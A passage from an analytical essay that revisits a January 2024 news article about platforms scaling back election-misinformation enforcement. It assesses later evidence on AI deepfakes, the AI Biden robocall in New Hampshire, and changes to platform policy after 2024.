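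Her most dramatic example was Elon Musk turning Twitter into the less restricted X. YouTube had decided that removing false claims about the 2020 election limited too much political speech. Meta had a similar policy and was also trying to play down news and politics in its apps. All three companies still had policies against inciting violence and misleading people about how to vote.

Cost was part of the explanation. Technology companies had laid off hundreds of thousands of people in 2023, and some executives said they wanted to keep their engineers and shrink other teams. Meta had cut more than 20,000 jobs. Musk wrote "Yeah, they're gone" about X's election integrity team.

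The companies were also under political pressure. Republicans were still angry that, before the 2020 election, the companies had suppressed a damaging story about Biden's son because they suspected it was Russian disinformation, which turned out to be unfounded. House Republicans had since used subpoenas to investigate academics and officials who flagged false posts, and some of the academics received threats. The Supreme Court was reviewing a ruling that the Biden administration had violated the First Amendment by asking platforms to crack down on COVID-19 misinformation.

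Meta's reply does not fit easily with the explanation about cost. A spokesperson told Edgerton that about 40,000 people, including outside contractors, worked on safety, up from about 35,000 in 2020. But that figure covers all safety work, so Meta could have increased it while cutting its elections staff. YouTube said its elections teams "remain vigilant" but gave no numbers, and X declined to comment.

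The article's strongest criticism of the platforms came from Mark Jablonowski, an executive at DSPolitical, an advertising technology company that works for Democrats. He called false posts that spread without paid promotion a "fundamental threat to American democracy". Edgerton made his affiliation clear. She also described Republican complaints about censorship at some length but did not quote anyone who made them.

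Meta did have one new policy for 2024, which required advertisers to disclose when they had used AI to create or alter material. The rule depended on advertisers telling the truth, and it did not cover the unpaid posts that worried Jablonowski.

### Did deepfakes matter?

Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told Edgerton there was not yet much evidence that AI-made content had materially affected disinformation. People had quickly debunked the best-known examples, including a picture of the pope in a puffer jacket and false reports of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved markets. But he expected this to change, and said election day was a particular risk because a deepfake could still create doubt for a short time.

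Something close to this had happened by the time the Columbian printed the article. On 21 January, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Edgerton probably finished the article before the calls were reported, since she wrote that the Davos meeting, which ended on 19 January, was "this week".

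The calls do not appear to have done much damage, and Biden won the primary easily. They also show a limit of her focus on platforms, because no social media policy could have stopped a phone call. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices, and it later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

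Later research mostly supports Brooking's first point. In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University published an analysis of 78 uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during the year's major elections.

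Neither result measures the effect on voters. Kapoor and Narayanan could study only the cases that journalists had noticed, and Meta counted only what its fact-checkers had reviewed. Still, if deepfakes had changed the outcome of the presidential election, there would probably be some sign of it by now.

Brooking was right to worry about timing. Days before the 2024 vote, a video spread online of a man claiming to be a Haitian immigrant who had voted several times in Georgia. State officials quickly said it was false, and American intelligence agencies attributed it to Russia. The makers seem to have staged it with actors, so they did not need AI. That is only weak reassurance about later elections, because the tools for imitating voices and producing video have improved a great deal since.

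### The platforms after 2024

In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the plaintiffs in the case lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue. The Court did not settle how far the government may press platforms to remove posts.

The platforms then moved further in the direction Edgerton had described. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. It also began recommending more political content again, reversing the retreat from politics she had reported. In September 2025 YouTube said it would give creators it had banned for spreading false claims about COVID-19 or elections a chance to return.

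In May 2024, by contrast, Meta began labelling AI-made images, video and audio in ordinary posts as well as advertisements, relying on technical markers in the files and on users' disclosures. This partly fulfilled the promise that Edgerton and Sink had left out of their article, though someone who wants to deceive voters can remove the markers and not disclose that they used AI.
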